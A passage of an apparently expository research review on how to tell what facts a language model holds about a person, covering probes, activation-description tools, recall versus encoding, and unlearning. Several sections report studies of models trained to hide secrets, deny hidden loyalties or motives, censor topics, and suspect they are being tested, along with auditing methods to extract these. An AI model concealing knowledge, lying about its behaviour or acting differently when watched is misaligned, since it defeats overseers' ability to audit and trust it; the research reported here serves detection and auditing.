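Other methods need no candidate answers. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models only an entity's name, such as Napoleon. They trained a probe called KEEN on the hidden states for the name to predict what share of questions about the entity the model would answer correctly. The probe also predicted how accurate the model's texts about the entity would be. Its predictions correlated more strongly with both measures than the entity's popularity did.

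This comes close to estimating the missing denominator. Suppose the probe predicts that the model can answer eight of ten standard questions about the harbour engineer, but the model's list covers only four of them. The difference would suggest that the list is incomplete, before anyone has asked the model a direct question. But the probe gives only a number, not the missing facts. It is also limited to the kinds of questions used to train it, so a probe trained on questions about birthplaces and jobs would not measure what the model knows about hobbies.

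*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) presents PEEK, a later method that predicts, without using hidden states, whether a language model knows a particular fact. PEEK first tests the model on a sample of facts. It then uses a separate model to turn each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and learns which embeddings go with known facts. In tests on four language models and three sets of general knowledge, the embeddings effectively predicted which other facts the models knew.

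PEEK needs only a model's answers, so it could work for a closed model such as ChatGPT's. Its success also makes probes like KEEN harder to interpret. The embedding model has no access to the target's weights, so its predictions must come from the facts themselves, perhaps from how well known they seem. A probe on a name may partly work the same way. KEEN did better than popularity alone, but an outside embedding would be a stronger baseline, since it can also reflect what kind of person or place the name suggests.

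Other work looks for signs that a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. Changing these features changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The features came from the version of the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused something already there. In the more recent tests on obscure facts described earlier, Aijaz and colleagues also found that hidden states separated known from unknown facts before the model answered.

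Ferrando and colleagues also found that these features disrupt the parts of the model that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This suggests that an account could be short or empty even though the weights hold some facts, because the model fails to recognise the name and the facts never reach the answer. This might explain some of the empty lists that Claude Opus 4.6 gave at low effort and filled in at high effort, though nobody examined the model's internal states in that test.

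However, recognising a name is a poor guide to how complete a model's account is. A model may recognise a politician's name and still omit most of what it learned about her. It may also recognise "Marie Martin" as a common French name, or as someone else's, without knowing any facts about the Marie Martin who asked.

### Turning internal states into text

A probe tests only for information that someone chose in advance, so researchers have built tools that describe a hidden state in words. The simplest tools produce single words or parts of words. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in which an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *LatentQA* goes further by training a second language model to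 answer open-ended questions about the first model's activations.

With such a tool, it can be unclear which model's knowledge the description contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this with tasks that separate what the two models know, and found that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge. For example, a larger model describing a smaller model's hidden states for a mayor's name might add facts that only the larger model had learned. The activations also contained enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so a description can seem to reveal a model's inner workings when it only repeats the input.

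Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to give the descriptions a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

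share of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

They first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised that share to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts contain some real information about what the model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, they indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation, and the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark,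 compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

These examples concern what a model is processing at one moment. A description of a single activation at one layer can miss facts stored in the weights. If the woman's name doesn't bring her running times into that activation, a faithful description won't mention them. The choice of layer also matters. In an audit of a model trained to hide a motive, the output of a tool that read one layer included the motive by name, but the output of one that read a later layer didn't.

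The descriptions also get details wrong. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims against the original text and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm important findings by other means.

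That is a serious weakness for checking an account of an entity, because the tool tends to invent details such as birthplaces, employers and dates. The only original text to check them against is the training data. The method also takes a lot of compute. The tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training a version for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

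Anthropic still considers the approach promising. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work towards uses that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations.

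For the woman in Lyon, a description that mentioned her running club would be a good reason to ask the model about the club directly, but not enough to show that the model had learned she was a member.

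## Are the missing facts absent or only hard to retrieve?

The harbour engineer's model couldn't answer direct questions about two of the ten planted facts. A probe might detect them, but using one requires access to the weights. Another test, which doesn't require that access, is to prompt the model with the beginning of a text that contained the fact. If the model learned the fact from that text, this may bring it out when a question doesn't.

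Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia passages in this way to separate encoded facts from known ones. The size of the gap depends partly on how strict each test is.

### One success or four

One of the tested facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band. The model receives the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off where three former members of another group form the band "along with bassist", and has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A chat model may continue the sentence sensibly without giving the name, so a second version ends with a question asking for it. The model has to answer both versions without reasoning first, because otherwise it might infer the name from other facts.

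The four questions that test knowledge come without the passage. Two are direct, meaning they ask for the item that appears later in the text, Paterson. The other two are reverse and ask which band he formed with the three musicians. Each direction has one version worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language.

The researchers put every question to the model eight times and had another model mark the replies:

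grade = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A model passes a question if its grade is above one half. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage tests, and as known only if it passes all four questions. One success is enough for encoding because a model is unlikely to keep producing an obscure name that it never stored, but it can fail to complete a passage for many reasons even if it has stored the name. Knowledge requires all four because a model may answer one question correctly only because the wording resembles the training text, and a user can't tell in advance which wording will work.

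These different standards would produce a gap even if all six tests were equally hard. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test independently would pass at least one of two tests 99 per cent of the time, but all four of the others only 66 per cent of the time. Real results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the true effect is probably smaller.

The grade ignores refusals, so this experiment can't measure how much a model withholds.

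### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge both with and without reasoning, which gives five possible profiles for a fact. For the fact that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, they would be:

- Encoding failure: the model can't complete the passage, and it fails at least one of the four questions even with reasoning.
- Recall failure: the model completes the passage, but still fails a question after reasoning, such as one that asks for the band.
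- Direct recall: the model completes the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: the model completes the passage, but needs to reason before it can answer all four questions.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails on the passage but answers the questions after reasoning. It may have worked out the club from other facts about the band, or the passage tests may have missed a fact that it had stored.

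The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Each fact had ten tasks, including multiple-choice versions of the four questions, and the experiment produced almost 4.5 million replies. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
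| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 25.8 per cent of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 33.7 per cent. With reasoning, these figures fell to about 11 and 12 per cent. Results from the Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, suggest that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

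Most of the facts that GPT-5 couldn't reliably retrieve were still available in one direction. Among the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions for 83 per cent, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for about 65 per cent, so it fell short in both directions for only about 8 per cent. The 33.7 per cent figure fairly measures how often the form of a question could keep a user from getting a fact, but it greatly overstates how many facts are inaccessible.

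### Guesses and well-known texts

A typical passage is about 100 words long and may contain enough clues to guess the missing fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, such as "South Africa" in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed the checks for guessability and ambiguity, and further filtering reduced these to the final 2,150.

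The smallest Gemma model encoded just 14 per cent of these, so the clues alone don't help a weak model much. But a stronger model is better at guessing as well as remembering, so it can probably do more with a clue like "Scottish band, formed in 1985". The researchers also raised the pass mark to 99 per cent, which in effect required every graded reply to be right, and the leading models still encoded nearly everything. However, a model might well give the same correct guess in all eight replies.

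A useful control would be to test the model on passages about facts it can't have learned, such as events after its training ended. The share it completed would show how much of the 95 to 98 per cent could be guesswork. Another control would be to plant facts and compare the model with an untrained copy, as suggested for probes.

Wikipedia is also unusually favourable material. The researchers chose it partly because they wanted facts that even small models might have encoded, and they acknowledge that the results may not hold for other texts. Many websites copy Wikipedia, so a model may have seen the same sentence many times and be able to recite it without being able to use the fact in it. For a club newsletter's facts about the woman in Lyon, encoding failure may well be the most common profile.

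### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 90.7 per cent of the rare facts and 98.4 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of about 8 points. Of the facts it encoded, it could retrieve 52.9 per cent of the rare ones and 77.8 per cent of the popular ones without reasoning, a gap of about 25 points. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to limits on how much a model can store. In the strongest models, retrieval now seems to be the larger problem, at least for facts in an encyclopedia.

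This suggests that a model's account of a little-known person will be short both because the model stored fewer facts about her and because it is worse at retrieving those it did store. A bare account is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the facts for her than for a politician. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes in her case, because even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is far more prominent than an old planning notice. Gemma 3 27B, which has less capacity than the leading models, encoded only 65.4 per cent of the rare facts. A leading model may show a similar drop once the facts are obscure enough.

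### Reversed questions

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't give A when asked about B, which they called the reversal curse. One natural interpretation was that a model stores a fact in only one direction. Other researchers have attributed the failure to left-to-right text prediction, the course of training, or imbalances in the training data.

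Calderon and colleagues tested that reading with their multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer, but when it could choose from four options, it scored 90.7 per cent on reverse questions and 86.0 per cent on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, 9 of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other 4 did worse by 0.3 to 6.5 points. In a later summary, Calderon and colleagues conclude that "the reversal curse is a recall problem", meaning that the model has the fact but can't produce it when the question is reversed.

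The result shows that the fact is in the model, but not that the model stores it in both directions. One reverse question, about which band Bobby Paterson formed, lists Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options. A model that can only go from a band to its bassist could check whether each option leads to Paterson, without having to work backwards from his name. The result therefore fits the older explanation as well as the newer one.

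Either way, the order in which a text presents its facts could matter a lot for accounts of private people. A politician's encyclopedia article opens with her name and then describes her career, but the woman in Lyon mostly appears in texts about something else. A race report gives the event and then the winner, and a planning notice may give the address before the applicant. A request for everything the model knows about her starts from her name, so the model has to recall these facts in the reverse order, which is harder. Its account might omit the race even though it would name her if asked who won. This would fit the GPTKB crawl, where most marriages appeared in only one partner's account.

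Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on free listing. The effect may be small in strong models, since reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Still, the prediction gives her a reason to ask about the clubs, streets and events in her life as well as about herself. She should treat the replies with caution, because a model asked who won an obscure race may make up a name.

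The wording of a question mattered much less than its direction. In 104 comparisons between formal and everyday versions of the questions, the researchers found no significant difference in overall success. A model could still have retrieved some facts with only one of the two wordings, provided such cases roughly balanced out.

### Why reasoning helps

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts that the models encoded but didn't directly know. Calderon and colleagues also asked models without this training to think step by step, which worked less well. According to the table, this recovered about a third of such facts for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for Gemma 3 27B.

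It isn't obvious why reasoning should help, since a model can't deduce where a band first played. Reasoning seems to help mainly with retrieving stored facts, not with inferring answers from other facts, because it recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts that a model didn't encode. For Gemini 3 Pro, that figure is based on only about 40 facts. With reasoning, the models trained to reason also got nearly all eight replies right on more questions. This consistency suggests that they didn't improve by giving more varied answers, one of which was more likely to be right. Only in the Gemma models did reasoning produce more occasional successes and fewer reliable ones.

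In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning affects retrieval, using three models in which it could be switched on and off. They asked 1,000 difficult factual questions and 1,000 simpler ones built from templates. Their main measure was the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning raised that share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps gained no more than single-step ones, so the benefit didn't come mainly from breaking down problems.

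Part of the gain came from computation alone. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On single answers, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on the difficult questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the others. Real reasoning gave 27.9 and 56.9 per cent, so the filler accounted for most of the improvement on this measure. A single "Let me think." did less well than the long version, so switching the model into its reasoning mode wasn't enough to produce the full gain. On the difficult questions, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

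The facts that a model recalls while reasoning also help it answer. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the answer from that list and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off, and it again answered correctly. Filler of the same length didn't help. They attribute most of the benefit of reasoning, measured over many attempts, to such related facts.

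This method of retrieval is less reliable when the model recalls false facts. Gemini answered 41.4 per cent of the difficult questions correctly when every fact it recalled while reasoning was true, but only 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because harder questions lead to both more false recollections and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

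Current models may not use reasoning as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, but its score on SimpleQA, a much harder set, rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. The training may therefore do little for facts as obscure as the Lyon woman's running times. Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a clear improvement in the reasoning, and in many cases the trained model just reached the right answer sooner.

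### What this means for free listing

All of these experiments test one named fact at a time, so an account could leave out much more than 25 to 33 per cent of the encoded facts. Kim and colleagues measured low coverage, but their result is weak evidence about this share because their model dates from 2023 and had no training in this kind of reasoning.

There is little evidence on how much reasoning adds to a list. In the closest test, by Giordano and Razniewski, more reasoning clearly helped only one of three models. They compared the lists with outside facts, so they couldn't tell whether the models had ever stored the facts that were still missing. Nobody seems to have taken facts that a model demonstrably encodes and counted how many appear in its account with and without reasoning. WikiProfile, a question set by Calderon and colleagues, isn't well suited to this because it contains at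 most three facts from any page. A set with many facts about each person would be better.

Writing a list may also work somewhat like reasoning, since each fact the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Naming a person's real employer might help the model recall their job title, but if it invents an employer, it could go on to invent colleagues.

### Hidden inside, or waiting for the right context?

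The probe experiment found signs of facts that a model never stated in 1,000 attempts, which could mean that some knowledge is detectable only in the model's internals. Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that the model can state such facts, but only in the right context, which researchers may not have found yet.

The results on reasoning give this some support. *Thinking to Recall* used the same four kinds of question as the probe experiment, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and found that reasoning let models produce correct answers they otherwise effectively couldn't. But it tested different, mostly more capable models, and took 100 samples rather than 1,000. To settle the matter, someone would have to take facts that a probe detects but a model never outputs, then try passages and reasoning on that same model. If the model then produced the facts, they were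 never hidden in any strong sense. If it didn't, the disagreement would continue, because other contexts might still work.

The passage test has a practical limit similar to the probe's, since it requires the document that contains the fact. If the woman in Lyon has kept the club newsletter, she can paste in the text up to her running time and see whether the model supplies the time. Repeating the test several times and trying it with an invented runner's name would help show whether the model is only guessing a plausible time.

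## What changes when a model has been trained to withhold?

Giving a model the start of a newsletter article may help it recall the Lyon woman's running time, but this is less likely to work if the model has been trained to withhold that time.

A model that withholds a fact still uses it when nobody asks for it directly, whereas a model that fails to retrieve a fact can't use it for the task at hand. For example, a model may recommend 18 milligrams of iron a day to a user, the amount for most women under 50, and then, when asked, reply that it cannot determine the user's gender.

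### Three kinds of secret-keeping model

The iron example comes from a set of models that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later used to test a method of their own. The set contains three kinds of secret:

- A secret word: copies of Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about one word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The training examples didn't contain the word, so each copy had to work it out from the hints.
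- The user's gender: other copies of Gemma learned to give answers that suit a woman, or answers that suit a man, and to refuse to state the gender.
- A secret instruction: Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow instructions that arrive in code, for instance to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing what they are.

Only the word and the gender are parametric knowledge, since the secret instruction is in the prompt. The training sets for these two were small, with a few hundred examples that introduced the secret and fewer that taught the model to hide it. They were mixed with about ten times as much ordinary chat, partly because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, very narrow training may leave traces in a model's hidden states that are unusually easy to read.

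The researchers also had to check that the models used their secrets. GPT-4 rated how clearly the word models' hints pointed to the right word. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, with one option correct for women and the other for men. For the models with secret instructions, a model rated their answers to 20 instructions that had not appeared in training. The researchers compared these results with those of models that were given the same information in plain text in their prompts.

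Training a model to deny a fact may change what it treats as true, so a denial alone doesn't show that the model is withholding anything. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. This makes earlier results on detecting their lies hard to interpret, whether the detectors succeeded or failed.

### Can an auditor guess the secret?

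In the main test, a second, less capable model acted as the auditor. It received one request and one reply, along with whatever a given method had extracted, and tried to name the secret. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. The table shows its results when the request asked for the secret directly.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Secret instruction |
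|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4% |
| Best method using inputs and outputs | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Best method reading internal states | 4.1% | 87.0% | 52.2% |

A random guess at gender would be right half the time, so the reply alone was useless. For the last column, GPT-4 scored how close each guess came to the real instruction and the researchers kept the best of the five scores, so it isn't strictly a success rate.

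Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs did best for all three kinds of secret. The most successful one didn't need the model's weights, but it did need control over parts of the conversation that chat software normally fills in. Methods that read internal states did worse, even with access to the weights. They were also less consistent, since a different one of them did best for each kind of secret.

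Raising the temperature, which makes the model's answers more random, helped little. The auditor's score rose from 50.5 to 59.8 per cent on gender and from 13.4 to 23.0 per cent on the instruction, partly because less coherent answers sometimes contained clues. On the secret word, the score stayed below 2 per cent. This fits the earlier point that repeating a request rarely brings out a fact that a model has learned to withhold.

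The secret word was the hardest to extract by any method. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had strongly suppressed that one English word. The 7.2 per cent and the much higher figures for the other two secrets are therefore partly a result of how they built the models.

### A refusal may not involve the secret

The methods that read internal states did much better when the word models were giving hints. The auditor guessed the word 42.1 per cent of the time from a hint alone and 85.1 per cent with the best information from the model's internal states.

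The researchers attribute the difference to the model having to use the word "gold" internally to give a good hint about gold, but not to refuse. It may refuse as soon as it detects a request for the secret, so its hidden states may contain no trace of the word.

They also ran the control that the earlier study of hidden knowledge lacked, by extracting the same kinds of information from the original Gemma model, which had never learned the secret word. Using this irrelevant information misled the auditor and lowered its success to between 9 and 30 per cent. The improvement with the secret-keeping models therefore came from what those models had learned in training.

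If ChatGPT refuses to give the address of a woman in Lyon, OpenAI could examine the model's hidden states during the refusal and find no trace of the address, even though the weights contain it. To find it, OpenAI would have to examine the model during a task that depended on where she lives.

Newer tools can extract more information when a model refuses to answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations, an approach that builds on *LatentQA*. On direct requests, their tool found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. It scored 59 per cent on the secret instruction, against 52 per cent for the earlier method. On two of the three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best method that used only inputs and outputs. But the tool often guessed wrongly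 and had not been trained to express uncertainty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines whether such a tool could develop blind spots for particular concepts if its training includes models that hide them.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested facts that the models had not been trained to hide. They taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as favourite food and country of origin. The tool received only the activations from a sentence giving the person's name, along with a question about one of the six attributes. It answered about 14 per cent of these questions correctly for the open models and about 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent correctly. When a model isn't withholding anything, reading its internal states is therefore a poor substitute for asking it.

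### Models that their developers trained to withhold

Planted secrets may be easier or harder to extract than those in commercial models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Chinese companies have trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the spiritual movement Falun Gong and China's treatment of its Uyghur minority. The models often refuse to answer or make false claims about these subjects, but sometimes answer correctly.

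Another test gave further evidence that a model can use facts that its own answers contradict. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81 per cent of its untruthful answers as inaccurate, and only 8 per cent of its truthful ones. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking flagged 96 per cent of its untruthful answers, but also 29 per cent of its truthful ones.

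The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions about 12 sensitive topics, and Qwen3-32B answered each five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They scored refusals higher than false answers, so the selection favoured questions that produced falsehoods. The results therefore can't show how often these models withhold facts in ordinary use.

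The researchers then needed a reference set of facts for each question, which they built in several steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answered each question 20 times.
2. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single factual claims, and software merged those with nearly the same meaning.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each claim was correct.
4. The researchers dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times in the 20 answers.

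This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the facts included that he was one of the main drafters of the manifesto Charter 08 and that an earlier Czechoslovak charter inspired it.

Each model answered every question ten times. For each fact, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether an answer mentioned it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then pooled the ten answers, a method they call interrogation. A fact counted as uncovered if more answers mentioned it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. So a fact that three answers mentioned and two contradicted would count as uncovered, even though a user who saw those five answers would not know which to believe.

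### What honesty training changed

One method the researchers tested was honesty training. They fine-tuned the models on conversations about unrelated subjects, in some of which an assistant misled the user. The user then asked whether the previous reply had been fully honest, and the assistant answered truthfully. Only this last answer was the training target. The table shows the results of interrogation as percentages of the reference facts.

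| Model | Condition | Uncovered | Contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Unchanged | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | After honesty training | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Unchanged | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | After honesty training | 77.3 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Unchanged | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Honesty training nearly tripled the share of facts uncovered from the smaller Qwen model. A single answer from the trained model mentioned 52.3 per cent of the facts on average, about twice what ten answers from the unchanged model uncovered together. Refusals fell from 17.6 per cent of answers to 0.9 per cent, but they can't have been the main cause of the missing facts, because before training the model gave false information on more of the facts than it left out.

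The model still made many false statements after training. For a fifth of the facts, its ten answers contradicted the fact more often than they stated it. The share of single answers containing at least one falsehood fell from 45.4 to 37.0 per cent, a small improvement compared with the rise in coverage, perhaps because an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. Of the facts it either mentioned or contradicted, the model got 38 per cent right before training and 78 per cent right afterwards.

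The larger Qwen model had less room to improve, and a method that changed only the input worked better on it than honesty training. That method uncovered 85.9 per cent of the facts, while the model's answers still contradicted 8.3 per cent.

GPT-4.1-mini's score is nearly perfect mostly because the researchers built the reference set from its own answers. The smaller Qwen model's 73 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much of its own knowledge it revealed. The set omits any facts that Qwen knew but GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentioned, and it may include some that Qwen never learned.

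### Where the extra facts came from

The training conversations had nothing to do with the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model that Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08. The developers' own Qwen3-32B generated them, so they didn't come from an uncensored Western model. The questions were the same before and after training, so clues in their wording can't explain the rise either. The extra facts must have come from what the model had already learned.

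Some of these facts may still have been inferences. One reference fact is that videos of a violent incident in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, which a model could guess from the nature of the event. But the share of facts the model contradicted fell by more than half after honesty training, and it would probably have risen if the training had merely made the model guess more freely.

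It is less clear that the training taught honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples not designed for honesty, also made answers more truthful, though by a smaller amount. When the researchers replaced the Alpaca answers with ones from DeepSeek, another censored model, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that further fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship training, or that the original Alpaca answers may carry over values from outside China. Either effect would bring out facts without making the model more honest in general.

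### Withholding and failed recall respond to different methods

In the Wikipedia experiment, reasoning helped models recall many of the facts they otherwise couldn't. It helped much less with censorship. Qwen3-32B uncovered 68.8 per cent of the facts without reasoning and 74.2 per cent with it, which is within the margin of error. The smaller model didn't improve at all, but that comparison is less reliable because the model kept reasoning even when the researchers tried to switch reasoning off.

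The contrast is clearer in larger models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before every answer, uncovered 26.1 per cent of the facts over ten attempts and never mentioned 49.1 per cent. When Casademunt and colleagues left reasoning on and changed only the text they gave it, it uncovered 92.0 per cent and contradicted 3.6 per cent. With a similar method, MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41.3 to 91.7 per cent and Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5 to 80.5 per cent. These models evidently had little trouble recalling the facts.

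This suggests a rough way to tell the two causes apart. If an omitted fact appears when the model reasons for longer, recall was probably the problem. If longer reasoning makes no difference but the fact appears readily in another context, the model was more likely withholding it. The test isn't conclusive for a single fact, because the right context can also help recall, as the Wikipedia passages did.

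### What a real audit would lack

The auditor in the first experiment had to find one secret of a known kind, either a word or the user's gender. Someone checking an account of the woman in Lyon doesn't know whether the model is withholding anything, let alone whether it is her address, a health condition or an old court case. Even after finding one withheld fact, the checker couldn't tell whether there were more.

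The researchers also knew the secrets when they chose their methods. They tried several variants of each method on separate test prompts and kept the best. Success rates on gender for ten variants of one method ranged from 44.6 to 88.0 per cent, so the worst did no better than guessing. Casademunt and colleagues likewise used the answers to ten questions for tuning. For a real person, nobody has the correct answers to tune against, unless the company also trains the model on facts about invented people.

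How a model learned to withhold also affects how hard it is to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they don't admit to when asked. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder. A method's success rate on one set of models therefore does not reliably predict its success on another. Cywiński and colleagues also expect secrets that emerge over several stages of training to be harder to extract than theirs, which came from a single round of fine-tuning. However, they gave the auditor only a single reply to work from, and they acknowledge that an ordinary conversation over several turns might have been enough to reveal the secrets.

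Censored topics are in some ways easier to audit than a person's private life, because anyone can look up what the models leave out. The models may even help identify these topics. According to the online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 answered one sensitive question, then wrote other questions that a censored system would avoid, which were very similar to those in the test. A model might similarly be able to list the kinds of personal detail it has learned to withhold, such as addresses and medical history, without revealing whether it has any for a particular person.

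Lie detectors won't reveal what a model leaves out either, because they judge only the statements it has made. They can flag a false birthplace but not a missing one. They may also fail on new kinds of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models. On lies unlike those in the training data, the detectors barely did better than a model simply asked to judge the statement. Asking a model about its own honesty can also mislead. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it answered yes for 21 per cent of its untruthful answers and 52 per cent of its truthful ones.

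Unlike outside auditors, a developer can keep copies of the model from before it was trained to withhold. Asking both versions the same questions about the woman would show which answers that training had removed. The earlier version would also fail to recall some facts and make others up, so the comparison would not produce a complete list. The developer would also have to keep the comparison in-house, because a method that gets her address out of the model for her would work just as well for a stranger.

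## After deletion, does silence show that the knowledge is gone?

Suppose OpenAI accepts the Lyon woman's deletion request and applies an unlearning method to its model. When she next asks about herself, the model replies that it has no information about her. This could mean that the facts she asked to delete are no longer in the weights (removal), or that they are still there but the model no longer produces them (suppression).

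Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Suppose a model learned that the harbour engineer was born in Porto, and a company then removed this fact. If the model had learned "Braga" instead, its weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer the model learned, θ is its weights after learning it, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. In practice nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers try to recover the fact instead. Success shows that the unlearning method only suppressed the fact, but after a failure it may be gone or they may not have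 found the right way to retrieve it.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set. This also damages other knowledge, so many versions train the model at the same time on a retain set of text it should still know.

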